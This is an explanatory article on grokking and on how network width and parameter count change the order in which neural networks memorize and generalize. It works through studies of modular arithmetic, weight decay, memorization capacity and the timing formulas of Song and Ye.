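# How model size affects whether neural networks memorize or generalize first

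## What is the race between memorizing and generalizing, and what counts as a network's size?

A neural network is a program whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network's answers match the known answers for a set of examples. Many different settings of the weights can achieve this. A memorizing solution stores the examples and fails on new ones, while a generalizing solution implements a rule that also works on examples outside the training data. A network can combine the two, and can move from one towards the other during training.

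A network's size affects both how fast it memorizes and how fast it generalizes. The same experiments can show that larger networks generalize sooner than smaller ones and that the larger networks are the ones that memorize first. Both can be true because "sooner" compares different networks, while "first" refers to the order in which one network memorizes and generalizes. The meaning of "larger" also depends on how size is measured.

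### One task with two solutions

Much of the evidence comes from small arithmetic tasks, because researchers know the rule and can list every possible question. One example is division modulo a prime number p, which uses the numbers from 0 to p − 1. Here a / b is the number whose product with b leaves a remainder of a when divided by p. With p = 7, 3 / 5 is 2, because 5 × 2 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7.

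Since b cannot be 0, there are p(p − 1) questions, or 9,312 for p = 97. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained networks on a random half of the questions (4,656 for p = 97) and tested them on the other half. The network receives each number as a bare symbol, with nothing in the input to indicate that 5 comes after 4.

A lookup table for the training half has 4,656 entries. Song and Ye allow log₂(p + 2) bits per answer, where the 2 covers the division and equals signs. That is about 6.6 bits per answer here, or roughly 31,000 bits for the whole table. The table has no entries for held-out questions, and a guess is right about once in 97 tries.

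A rule can be far more compact than a list of memorized answers. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, point out that, apart from zero, division modulo p is the same as subtraction modulo p − 1 with the numbers relabeled. For example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3 modulo 7: 3 is 3¹, 5 is 3⁵ and 2 is 3². Dividing 3 by 5 therefore means subtracting the exponents. The result is 1 − 5 = −4, which is 2 modulo 6, so the answer is 3², or 2. Once a network has placed the symbols in the right order around a ring, it can answer questions it didn't see in training by moving around the ring.

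Trained networks do find solutions of this sort. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) examined a network of 24 units that adds modulo 67. They found that its weights rise and fall in regular waves as the input number increases, which amounts to computing positions on a circle. When they supplied the circle in advance, five units with a total of 20 weights gave perfect accuracy. A rule like this stays the same size as training examples are added, while a lookup table grows.

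### Memorizing first, or generalizing first

Power and colleagues discovered the more famous order, in which generalization arrives well after the network has fitted its training data, and named it grokking. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on half of the division table for p = 97. Accuracy on the training questions was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out questions barely moved until step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. They chose this extreme example to show how late generalization can begin. With more training data, training and held-out accuracy tended to rise together.

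Generalization develops more gradually than the jump in held-out accuracy suggests. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) tracked the internal workings of a network learning modular addition and found three phases. The network memorized during the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data). Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 it built most of the circular rule while held-out performance stayed flat, and from then until epoch 14,000 it removed the memorized answers. A time to generalize measured from held-out accuracy therefore marks when the rule came to dominate the output, which can be long after the rule began to form.

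A network can also generalize first and memorize later. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) gave transformers eight labeled pictures of handwritten characters, followed by a ninth picture to label. Three of the eight came from the same class as the ninth, so a network could copy the label from the input. This is in-context learning, which means solving a task from examples in the input without changing the weights. But each class kept the same label throughout training, so the network could also store the labels in its weights. To tell the two strategies apart, Singh and colleagues tested the networks with randomly reassigned labels, where only copying from the input works. The networks learned to copy first, then slowly switched to stored labels over tens of millions of steps, while the training loss (the measure of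 error that training reduces) kept falling. Earlier work had missed this because it stopped at 500,000 steps. When a memorizing solution replaces a generalizing one in this way, the change is called transience.

A network can memorize its training data, later generalize, and then generalize less well as training continues. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, trained a three-layer network on 1,000 images of digits for ten million steps. The network memorized the images, then grokked, reaching its best test accuracy at around a million steps. Its test accuracy later fell to about 50%, while its training accuracy stayed perfect.

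### Weight decay

Most of these experiments depend on weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks the weights. Each training step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate (how far the weights move per step) and λ is the strength of the decay, and then makes the usual correction for errors. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, the values Power and colleagues used in most of their runs, a weight that the error corrections leave unchanged loses half its size in about 700 steps.

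Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that training favours a rule over a list of stored answers when the rule is more efficient, meaning that it produces the same output scores with smaller weights. Training rewards confident correct answers, which require large scores and therefore large weights, while weight decay shrinks the weights. Together, these pressures gradually strengthen the more efficient mechanism at the expense of the other. On a large enough training set, the rule is more efficient because the list needs extra weight for every additional answer.

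Varma and colleagues built a simulation with one memorizing and one generalizing mechanism, and set the speed and efficiency of each by hand. When the generalizing mechanism was slower to learn but more efficient, the simulation grokked, meaning it generalized long after it had memorized. When the two mechanisms learned at the same speed, the delay disappeared. When the generalizing mechanism was both slower and less efficient, the simulation never generalized. Speed and efficiency are therefore separate properties, and a change in network size could in principle alter one without the other.

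Up to a point, stronger weight decay shortens the delay between memorizing and generalizing. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) derives a delay proportional to (1/ηλ) × log(V_mem / V_post), where V_mem and V_post are the sums of the squared weights at memorization and after generalization. In the simplest case, doubling the decay λ halves the delay. The formula has no separate term for width or depth. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) reports experiments in which raising λ from 0.1 to 3 cut the delay by more than a factor of ten. Pearce and colleagues found that as decay increases, a network goes from staying stuck on its memorized answers, to memorizing and then generalizing, to generalizing straight away, to learning nothing.

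Grokking does not require weight decay, though. Power and colleagues' million-step example and Prakash and Martin's main run on digits both grokked without it. Weight decay also affects transience. Singh and colleagues kept in-context learning from fading, for as long as they trained, with a moderate penalty on the squared weights, which is closely related to weight decay. Prakash and Martin saw a much smaller late collapse in their digit network when they turned on weight decay. Two studies of model size may therefore disagree mainly because they used different weight decay settings.

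### Four quantities that sound alike

The memorization time, T_mem, is the training time a network needs to fit the training data by storing it. The generalization time, T_gen, is the training time it needs to reach high accuracy on data outside the training set. The generalization delay is the time between fitting the training data and generalizing, and is zero when both happen together.

Researchers measure T_mem in two ways. Kataria uses the first step at which accuracy on the real training questions passes 99%. But a network can also reach that accuracy by learning the rule, so this doesn't always measure the time to memorize. Song and Ye instead measure T_mem on a second network of the same size trained on random labels, which it can only memorize because there is no rule to learn. They measure the delay in the run on real division, so it is not T_gen minus T_mem, since those two times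 come from different runs.

We can now ask four separate questions about a network: whether there is a delay, how long it lasts, how long the network takes in total to generalize, and which solution it ends with.

Whether generalization counts as delayed depends partly on the researcher's definition. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, sorted training runs into four outcomes: comprehension (prompt generalization), grokking (delayed generalization), memorization without generalization, and confusion, where the network fails even to fit the training data. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) uses the same four names but different criteria, and *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023) uses its own definition.

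| Study | Training data fitted at | Generalized at | Counts as grokking |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards Understanding Grokking* | 90% | 90% | gap of at least 1,000 steps |
| *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* | 95% | 95% | held-out accuracy below 50% when the training data are fitted |
| Song and Ye | 99% | 98% | gap above zero in all ten repeat runs |
| Kataria | 99% | 95% | any run that generalizes within 150,000 steps |
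| *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* | 100% | 100% | any run that generalizes |

Suppose a run reaches 90% accuracy on the training data at step 500 and on held-out data at step 1,200. Its held-out accuracy was 30% when its training accuracy hit 95%, and it later passes 95% on both. The first test in the table classifies this run as comprehension, and the second classifies it as grokking. If larger networks shorten every delay, a study with a 1,000-step cut-off could report that grokking disappears with size, while one that counts any positive gap as grokking reports no change.

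Within Kataria's study alone, the delay ranges from 100 steps to more than 100,000. The delay can also lengthen while T_gen falls. In Song and Ye's experiments, both T_gen and T_mem fall as networks grow, but T_mem falls faster, so the delay appears in the larger networks.

Both times record only when accuracy first crosses a threshold, so they don't show which solution the network keeps. Song and Ye also end a run once it has crossed both thresholds. In such data, a network that would later lose its rule looks the same as one that would keep it. Only long runs like those of Singh and colleagues can show the difference.

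### What "larger" means

Width is the number of units or channels in a layer, and depth is the number of layers. Parameter count is the total number of weights, and it grows faster with width than with depth. Song and Ye's transformers have two layers and 32d² + (2p + 9)d parameters, where d is the width. For p = 97, doubling the width from 64 to 128 nearly quadruples the count, from about 144,000 to about 550,000, while doubling the depth would roughly double it. Two networks with the same parameter count can therefore have different shapes, and a finding about width need not hold for depth. Song and Ye varied width in their main experiments, so their results "by parameter count" show the effect of making networks wider.

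Capacity is the most information, in bits, that a network of a given design can store under a given training procedure. Researchers estimate it by training on more and more random labels until the amount stored stops rising. In Song and Ye's networks, capacity grows nearly in proportion to parameter count, at about 0.8 bits per parameter. Because the definition includes the training procedure, changing the optimizer or training length could change a network's measured capacity without changing its size in any other sense.

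### Steps, epochs and computation

A step is one update of the weights, and an epoch is one pass through the training data. The number of steps in an epoch depends on the batch size, which is the number of examples used for each update. Song and Ye use batches of 512, so an epoch takes ten steps for p = 97 and nineteen for p = 139. Kataria uses the whole training set at every step, so an epoch is one step. Suppose one network generalizes after 200 epochs of ten steps and another after 400 epochs of one step. The first network takes half as many epochs as the second but five times as many steps, 2,000 compared with 400.

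A larger network can generalize in fewer steps but still need more computation, because each step takes more arithmetic operations. Kataria found that doubling the width of a simple network cut the steps to generalize by a factor of about 1.2. Each step took about four times as many operations, so the wider network needed roughly 3.3 times the computation. The factor of 1.2 rests on only three widths, but it would have to be above four for the wider network to need less computation.

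Some made-up numbers, in steps, show how these distinctions combine.

| Network | T_mem | T_gen | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network A | 1,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| Larger A: both processes four times faster | 250 | 1,250 | 1,000 |
| Small network B | 6,000 | 4,000 | 0 |
| Larger B: memorizing ten times faster, generalizing twice as fast | 600 | 2,000 | 1,400 |

In case A, generalizing takes five times as long as memorizing in both networks, so size does not change the order. But the gap shrinks from 4,000 steps to 1,000, and someone who looked only at the gap might conclude that size favours generalizing. In case B, the order reverses. The small network learns the rule before it could have stored the answers, while the larger one stores the answers first, even though it generalizes in half as many steps as the small one. If each step takes four times as much computation in the larger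 networks, the larger network in case A needs the same total computation to generalize as the small one, and the larger network in case B needs twice as much as the small one.

The arithmetic treats memorizing and generalizing as independent processes. In a real network, both use the same weights, and Song and Ye acknowledge that their T_gen probably includes some memorizing. The example is therefore more reliable for predicting the direction of an effect than its size.

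## Do larger networks memorize faster, and how much can they store?

Larger networks can store more, and in most experiments they also memorize the same examples in fewer passes through the data. More weights should provide more storage, but the faster memorization is harder to explain, because room for more examples doesn't by itself make each training step more effective.

### Measuring capacity

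In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured capacity with sequences of 64 tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. They drew every token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so the earlier tokens in a sequence help predict the next one only if the network has stored that sequence.

Each random token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits of information. If a trained network gives the correct token a probability of one half, only 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so the network has stored 10 of the 11. A network that guesses uniformly has stored nothing. For N sequences of S tokens from a vocabulary of V, the total is

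bits stored = N × S × log₂ V + Σ log₂ q,

where q is the probability the network gives to each correct token, and the sum covers every token in the training set. Since q is at most 1, the second term is zero or negative, and it subtracts whatever the network failed to store.

Morris and colleagues enlarged the dataset until this count levelled off, and took its highest value as the capacity. One network with 6.86 million parameters had a capacity of 25.1 million bits (3.65 bits per parameter), equivalent to about 35,700 complete sequences. Most of their networks, which ranged from about 100,000 to 20 million parameters, stored close to 3.5 or 3.6 bits per parameter.

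These figures are for weights stored at 16-bit precision. Doubling the precision to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so training leaves most of the extra precision unused.

Capacity follows parameter count closely but not perfectly. At a width of 256, going from one layer to eight multiplied the parameters by 5.2 and the capacity by 6.6. At a width of 32, the same change roughly doubled the parameters but raised capacity by only about 50%. Very narrow, deep networks seem to store less per parameter, at least under this training procedure.

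All these values are lower bounds, because training may not find the weights that would store the most. On the two largest datasets, of 4 and 8 million sequences, one network finished below its plateau. Each sequence had appeared only about 500 and 250 times, respectively, and Morris and colleagues expect that longer training would have closed the gap.

### Why other estimates are lower

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much factual information language models store. They trained models on short English biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. These details amount to about 47.6 bits per person, excluding the name. The storage measurement counts the names and details, but not the wording around them. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, models of 1 million to 500 million parameters stored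 up to about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. With 100 appearances, the peak was about 1 bit per parameter.

Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) reported a lower figure in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*. They trained transformers on 100,000 random sequences of 100 binary digits and counted a sequence as memorized once the network predicted 90% of its digits correctly. Some sequences appeared far more often than others, as some words do in natural text. Capacity again grew in proportion to parameter count, at 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter. Song and Ye obtained their figure of about 0.8 with the method of Morris and colleagues.

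| Study | What the network stores | Training conditions | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | every token of random sequences | a million steps | 3.5–3.6 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | facts about invented people | 1,000 appearances per fact | about 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | facts about invented people | 100 appearances per fact | about 1 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | random binary sequences | rare sequences appear seldom | 0.5–1 |
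| Song and Ye | one random label per example | dropout and strong weight decay | about 0.8 |

The amount of training explains part of the spread in the estimates. Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate halved when they cut the number of times each fact appeared in training from 1,000 to 100. In the experiments of Morris and colleagues, each sequence would have appeared more than 50,000 times if the dataset had been just large enough to fill the 6.86-million-parameter network. In the longest runs by Nguyen and colleagues, the rarest sequence appeared only about 40 times.

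How much a network stores also depends on how it is trained. Song and Ye used strong weight decay and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network at each step. Both make it harder to memorize arbitrary details. Irrelevant data can also reduce storage. When Allen-Zhu and Li made seven-eighths of the training tokens useless text, storage of useful facts fell by a factor of 20 when each fact appeared 100 times, but only by a factor of 1.3 when each appeared 1,000 times. So most of the loss at 100 appearances came from too little training, not limited capacity.

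The studies also count memorization differently. Nguyen and colleagues give no credit for a sequence that is 80% correct, while Morris and colleagues count every partial gain. No experiment has changed these conditions one at a time, so we don't know how much each one contributes to the gap between 0.8 and 3.6 bits per parameter. These figures are safest for comparing networks trained in the same way.

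### How much faster do larger networks memorize?

An early experiment suggested that increasing a network's size speeds up memorization more than it speeds up the learning of patterns. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues trained two-layer networks on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, with some of the images replaced by random noise. They counted the epochs each network needed to label every training image correctly. Adding units reduced that number, and the reduction was larger when the data contained more noise. On real digits, extra units soon stopped helping.

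Arpit and colleagues concluded that the networks fitted real digits partly by learning patterns that many images share, which takes fewer units than storing each image separately. They measured the time to fit the training data, not the time to generalize, so their results don't show directly whether the networks memorize or generalize first.

In *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022), Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues extended the question to language models with 125 million, 355 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They counted a token as memorized if the model ranked it as the most likely next token given the preceding text. Their measure, T(N, τ), is the number of times a model with N parameters must see each training example to memorize a fraction τ of the tokens.

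On 103 million tokens of Wikipedia text, T(N, 0.9) fell with every increase in model size. At τ = 0.4, size made almost no difference because every model reached that threshold within a few epochs. Tirumala and colleagues also used a corpus of 39 billion tokens, which was too large for repeated passes, so they counted training updates instead. Larger models again needed fewer updates.

Tirumala and colleagues found one case in which larger models did not always memorize faster: language models trained to fill in hidden words rather than predict the next one. On the Wikipedia text, the smaller of these models were faster to memorize a given share of the tokens, up to a point between 60% and 70%, beyond which the larger ones were faster. On the larger corpus, the larger models were faster at every threshold tested.

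This measure doesn't isolate storage, because a model can predict "States" after "United" without having stored the sentence. Larger models are better at learning such regularities, so part of their advantage may come from generalization.

Nguyen and colleagues ruled out that possibility by using random digits, and larger transformers still memorized any given sequence in fewer training steps. This result did not extend to their very largest models, which failed to train properly at the single learning rate they used. Song and Ye's results with random labels are consistent with faster memorization in larger networks. They found that memorization time grows exponentially with the capacity fraction, which is the information to be memorized divided by the network's capacity.

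Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, tested a different type of network, which applies small filters across a picture. They used eight widths, the widest 128 times the narrowest, and 3,125 to 50,000 small photographs. In some runs they randomized the labels, and in others they replaced the photographs with random pixels. Each run lasted at most 100 epochs.

Wider networks could memorize larger datasets within the 100-epoch limit. With random labels, the width required grew roughly as the number of examples to the power 0.4, so twice as many examples needed about 1.3 times the width. That means about 1.7 times as many parameters, because the parameter count grows roughly with the square of the width. If capacity were exactly proportional to parameter count and nothing else mattered, twice as many examples would need twice as many parameters. But a network could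 fail either because it lacked capacity or because it learned too slowly, and the results don't separate the two. Attri and Guth also ran each setting only once.

### Why extra weights speed up storage

All examples share the same weights, so a training step that reduces the error on one example can increase the error on another. The gradient for an example lists how strongly each weight affects the error on that example. If g_A and g_B are the gradients for examples A and B, a small training step on A changes the error on B by about −η × (g_A · g_B), where η is the learning rate. If no weight affects both errors, the product is zero and the error on B stays about the same.

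Two randomly chosen directions in weight space overlap less when a network has more weights. Their typical overlap, measured as a cosine from −1 to 1, is about 1/√P for P weights, or 0.01 for 10,000 weights and 0.001 for a million. The formula holds for random directions but is only a guide for real gradients, because similar inputs produce related gradients.

Small conflicts add up when a network has to preserve thousands of answers. Song and Ye model this by supposing that each stored example blocks c directions in which the weights could otherwise move. If those directions are random, each example removes on average a fraction c/P of an update's squared length. After n examples, the expected fraction left is

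(1 − c/P)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nc/P).

This example uses the 4,656 training questions for division modulo 97, with c set to 98, one less than the number of possible output symbols. In the network of width 64 (about 144,000 parameters), 4% of the squared length remains, compared with 44% in the network of width 128 (about 550,000 parameters). If memorization time is inversely proportional to the fraction that remains, the wider network should memorize about ten times faster.

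Only the formula for the surviving fraction follows from the mathematics. Song and Ye assume the random directions and the link to training time. They also chose c after seeing their measurements, so the model's rough agreement with their data is weak support for it. Nobody has measured how many directions a stored example blocks in these networks.

In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence of interference. They trained language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text, with occasional examples of an invented task in which the model compares two tokens according to a hidden order. They measured how closely updates from the ordinary text aligned with the direction that would change performance on the task. The average cosine was 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model and close to zero in the 1-billion-parameter model.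 Larger models also kept more of what they had learned about the task between examples.

Huang and colleagues proved part of the explanation for a simplified linear network. The gradient from common tasks is at most 2√(λδ) in size, where δ is the error remaining on those tasks and λ is a constant set by the data. A wider network can make δ smaller, so common tasks disturb its weights less and progress on rare tasks has time to accumulate. But the invented task has a rule, so these results support the idea of interference but don't test how networks store random labels.

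Tirumala and colleagues found a similar pattern in forgetting. They trained models once on a batch of new text and then resumed normal training. Accuracy on the batch fell and then plateaued, at a higher level in larger models. This could reflect better retention, but larger models also predict unfamiliar text better, which would raise their final accuracy even if they had forgotten the batch entirely.

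A wider network also changes its output more in a single training step. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of d units' activities hᵢ. For a learning rate η and an error signal e, one step changes the weight of unit i by η × e × hᵢ, which changes the output by η × e × Σhᵢ². If the activities stay the same size as the network widens, the sum has more terms and the change grows in proportion to d. With η = 0.001, e = 1 and every activity equal to 1, the output moves by 0.1 in a network of 100 units and by 0.4 in a network of 400.

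This calculation is exact for the final layer under those assumptions, but a researcher can remove the effect by changing the learning rate, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Tirumala and colleagues trained several model sizes at a range of learning rates, and the larger models reached 90% memorization sooner at each one, so choosing the best tested rate for a small model would not have closed the gap. Attri and Guth scaled the starting weights and learning rates with width to keep step sizes comparable, and wider networks could still memorize more within 100 epochs.

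Transformers also get better at memorizing with practice, and larger ones keep improving for longer. Nguyen and colleagues call this meta-memorization. In their 12-layer models, a sequence ten times further down the popularity ranking needed about a fifth as many presentations to be memorized. The models got to the less popular sequences later in training, when they had already memorized many others.

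To check that practice was the cause, they replaced the whole training set with new random sequences partway through. Accuracy fell to chance and then recovered much faster than it had risen the first time. After the switch, their largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorized some new sequences after a single presentation. The rate of improvement followed the same power law at every size, but smaller models stopped improving sooner.

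With practice, the network seems to learn a way of identifying sequences. A transformer has attention layers, which gather information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process that information at each position. Nguyen and colleagues found that the attention layers learned to produce a distinctive signal for each sequence, even for new ones. When they put the old feed-forward weights back into a network trained on the new set, it recovered part of its memory of the old set.

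One hypothesis is that larger models memorize faster because their attention layers can pass on more information about which sequence they are reading. A simplified model with a limit on this information reproduced the effect, but nobody has shown that the limit sets memorization speed in full-sized language models. Models can also store facts without feed-forward layers. Allen-Zhu and Li removed those layers and still reached about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 appearances of each fact, although capacity fell by a factor of more than 1.5 at 100 appearances.

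Attri and Guth found that, at four times the base width, each random label needed fewer presentations when the dataset was larger. Their fitted curve gives about 59 epochs to reach 95% accuracy on 3,125 examples and 36 epochs on 50,000. Practice might also explain this result. If examples only interfered with one another, a larger dataset should take more epochs, as it does in Song and Ye's networks.

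This may be partly because an epoch of the larger dataset contained 16 times as many updates. But the number of epochs still fell for random labels when Attri and Guth increased the batch size and learning rate to keep the updates per epoch constant. The two studies may also cover different ranges. Fifty thousand labels from ten classes carry only about 166,000 bits, and the network probably has millions of weights, so interference may have been slight. Attri and Guth did not identify the cause.

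### Random labels, recited text and facts

Random labels show the link between size and memorization most clearly, because a network can fit them only by storing them. Another test is to give a language model the start of a training passage and check whether it produces the rest verbatim. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that larger models reproduce more of their training data. Models also reproduce more when a passage appears many times in the data or when the prompt is longer. All three relationships are log-linear, so each tenfold increase in model size adds a similar amount of reproduced text.

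A model can store information about a passage without being able to recite it. In one test, Morris and colleagues could tell training passages from new ones almost perfectly (a score of 0.97 out of 1) from the model's errors alone, yet the model recited none of the training passages. A model can also complete a passage it never stored. When the training set was large and free of duplicates, their models completed new passages about as often as training passages. Recitation rates can therefore rise with size partly because larger models are better at predicting text.

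Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 2 bits per parameter covers facts that a model can produce in answer to a new question, not just in their original sentence. It depends on training data that words each fact in different ways. In their earlier work, models trained on a single version of each biography could recite the text but answered almost no questions about it.

The number of facts a model can store grows in proportion to its size, as does the amount of random data. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024), as summarized in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), found this relationship and estimated that storing every fact in the public database Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters trained for 100 epochs. There is less evidence on speed, but *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* also cites work in which models with 7 billion parameters acquired facts more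 effectively than models with 1 billion.

Memorizing faster does not necessarily make a model faster at drawing inferences from what it has memorized. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) further trained Pythia language models of different sizes and tested whether they correctly extended newly learned properties to related categories. The larger models memorized faster but made fewer of the correct extensions over the first 1,000 steps.

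## How large must a network be before it memorizes first?

In the networks that Song and Ye trained, increasing the size speeds up memorization more than generalization, so at some size memorization should start to come first. They looked for that size by comparing the memorization time, T_mem, with the generalization time, T_gen. The size at which the two times cross predicts well how the onset of grokking shifts from one prime to the next, but it predicts the onset itself less accurately.

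### Comparing networks after a fixed training time

An earlier experiment produced something like grokking by changing only network size. In *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023) trained two-layer transformers of many widths on division modulo 97 for 400,000 steps each, then compared the finished networks. Training accuracy became high at a smaller width than test accuracy, so networks of intermediate width had memorized without generalizing. As width increased, test loss fell, rose around the width at which networks could just fit the training data, and then fell again, a pattern known as double descent.

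This doesn't necessarily contradict a result in which larger networks memorize first, because Davies and colleagues checked every network at the same step. Suppose a narrow network memorizes at step 10,000 and generalizes at step 1,000,000, while a wide one memorizes at step 2,000 and generalizes at step 200,000. Both memorize first, yet at step 400,000 only the wide network has generalized. Checking at a single step can show that larger networks generalize sooner, but not whether each network memorized or generalized first. Davies and colleagues also used almost no weight decay (0.00001, compared with 1 in Song and Ye's main experiments).

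They explained their result by supposing that a network learns several patterns at different speeds. Each pattern's success on the training data follows an S-shaped curve with its own speed, midpoint and ceiling. In division, the network first learns that zero divided by anything is zero, which answers 96 of the 9,312 questions and briefly raises held-out accuracy. It then memorizes the training examples, which pushes accuracy on the other held-out questions below chance, and it learns the general rule last.

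Davies and colleagues chose the speeds by hand, so their model shows that different speeds could produce grokking, but it can't predict the network size at which grokking starts. Predicting that size required measuring the speeds.

### Three outcomes as networks grow

Song and Ye trained two-layer transformers with one attention head on division modulo each of the ten primes from 97 to 139. Their main comparison used widths from 20 to 256. For each prime and width, they trained ten networks with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the split between training and held-out questions. Runs lasted up to 5,000 epochs, with weight decay of 1 and dropout of 0.2.

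T_gen is the average number of epochs a network takes to reach 99% accuracy on the held-out questions. T_mem comes from random-label runs with as many examples as there are training questions. Each example has four random symbols and a random label, so memorizing either set takes the same number of bits. For p = 113, the 6,328 training questions take log₂ 115 ≈ 6.85 bits each, or about 43,300 bits in total.

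In the division runs, a network size counts as grokking only if all ten seeds show a delay of at least one epoch. The onset is the smallest size that meets this test.

The narrowest networks fail to fit even the training questions. Networks of intermediate width reach high training and held-out accuracy together, while the widest fit the training questions first and generalize later.

Networks can generalize without a delay even when they have well over the number of parameters needed to store the whole table of answers. At the measured capacity of 0.785 bits per parameter, the table for p = 113 needs about 55,200 parameters. For p = 107, a network of width 62 has about 136,800 parameters, 2.8 times as many as the table for that prime needs, and at least one of its ten runs generalized without a delay. Some networks too small to hold the table for their prime also generalize, presumably because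 the rule takes less room than the table.

The reason seems to be that a network can have room for the answers and still be slow to store them. For p = 113, a network of width 56 has about 113,500 parameters, so the table would fill only half its capacity. When Song and Ye trained two such networks on random labels, with extra training time, the networks took 10,416 and 11,724 epochs to memorize them. At widths of 50 and 52, where the table would fill 60% and 56% of capacity, neither of the two runs finished within 30,000 epochs. Song and Ye's formula for generalization, given below, puts T_gen at about 230 epochs for the network of width 56, so the network can learn the rule first even though the memorized table would fit.

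### Does the crossing predict the onset?

For each prime, Song and Ye plotted average T_mem and average T_gen against parameter count, found the size at which the curves crossed, and compared it with the onset of grokking. The rank correlation across the ten primes was 0.988, so the two measures put the primes in the same order except for one neighbouring pair.

A high rank correlation is easy to get here, because larger primes have more questions and almost any measure of difficulty rises with p. So Song and Ye also compared the crossing with simpler predictors, and it did better than both the prime alone and the number of parameters needed to store the table. Under the usual assumptions of the test, an improvement that large would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 times in each comparison. Adding the prime to a model that already used the crossing made no detectable difference,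 although a small one could easily be missed with only ten data points.

The onset also grows faster than the table. Between p = 97 and p = 139, the onset rises by a factor of 3.1, roughly as p^3.15, while the number of bits in the table grows by a factor of 2.2. If grokking began whenever capacity reached a fixed multiple of the table's size in bits, the two would grow at the same rate.

The crossing is less accurate as an estimate of size. The onset typically came at 32% fewer parameters than the crossing, and this gap was too consistent across primes to be chance. Under other reasonable definitions of the thresholds and the onset, the typical gap ranged from 31% to 51%, and the rank correlation stayed above 0.96.

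The onset also depends on the number of seeds, because a single run without a delay disqualifies a size. Song and Ye filled in the missing seeds or matched the data for 269 combinations of prime and width, and 12 of them stopped counting as grokking. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) found that changing only the number of processor threads reversed the outcome in 49 of 300 paired runs of a tiny transformer, with no detectable change in the overall rate. Song and Ye's runs were steadier. When they repeated 235 of them on a different type of processor, only one changed between having a delay and having none.

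Many of the delays near the onset are also very short. For p = 113, the shortest delays at widths 62, 64 and 66 were 2, 3 and 2 epochs. Two epochs are 26 training steps, while the delay in Power and colleagues' extreme example was nearly a million steps.

Networks with delays this short probably didn't store the whole table first. At width 64, two networks took an average of 814 epochs to memorize random labels, while the formula for T_gen gives about 175 epochs. Yet all ten division runs at that width had a delay. A network can store its last few training questions while it learns the rule, and so reach 99% on the training set slightly before it reaches 98% on the held-out set. Delays may therefore begin at the size where memorizing starts to help, rather than the size where memorizing alone would be faster than learning the rule.

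### Two formulas for the two times

Song and Ye summarized their measurements with two formulas, both in epochs:

T_gen = A × p^a × P^(−b)

T_mem = B × e^(γf), where f = K / (C × P)

P is the number of parameters, K is the number of bits in the table, C is the capacity per parameter, and f is the capacity fraction. The fitted values are approximately A = 7.86 × 10⁸, a = −0.45, b = 1.109, B = 2.97, γ = 15.47 and C = 0.785.

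Doubling the parameter count divides T_gen by about 2.2 at any size. It also reduces T_mem, by a larger factor when the table would fill more of the network's capacity. If the table would fill 40% of capacity, doubling the parameters cuts f from 0.4 to 0.2 and divides T_mem by e^(15.47 × 0.2), or about 22. If the table would fill only 4%, doubling divides T_mem by about 1.4.

The negative value of a means that a network of a given size generalizes in fewer epochs when the prime p is larger. But T_gen rises with p when measured in training steps, because the number of questions grows with the square of p and each epoch therefore contains more steps.

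The table below applies the formulas to p = 113.

| Parameters | Capacity fraction f | T_gen (epochs) | T_mem (epochs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.55 | 267 | about 15,000 |
| 200,000 | 0.28 | 124 | 212 |
| 243,000 | 0.23 | 100 | 100 |
| 400,000 | 0.14 | 57 | 25 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.06 | 21 | 7 |
| 5,000,000 | 0.01 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

At 200,000 parameters, for example, f = 43,300 / (0.785 × 200,000) ≈ 0.276, so T_mem = 2.97 × e^(15.47 × 0.276) ≈ 212. Generalizing takes 124 epochs, so it comes first. Doubling the network to 400,000 parameters divides T_mem by more than eight but T_gen by only a little over two, so memorizing comes first.

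The formulas cross at about 243,000 parameters, but every seed already had a delay at width 62, or about 138,000 parameters. This gap is larger than the 32% gap described above because the formulas smooth out the measured curves. Across the ten primes, the delay typically began 46% below the parameter count where the formulas cross.

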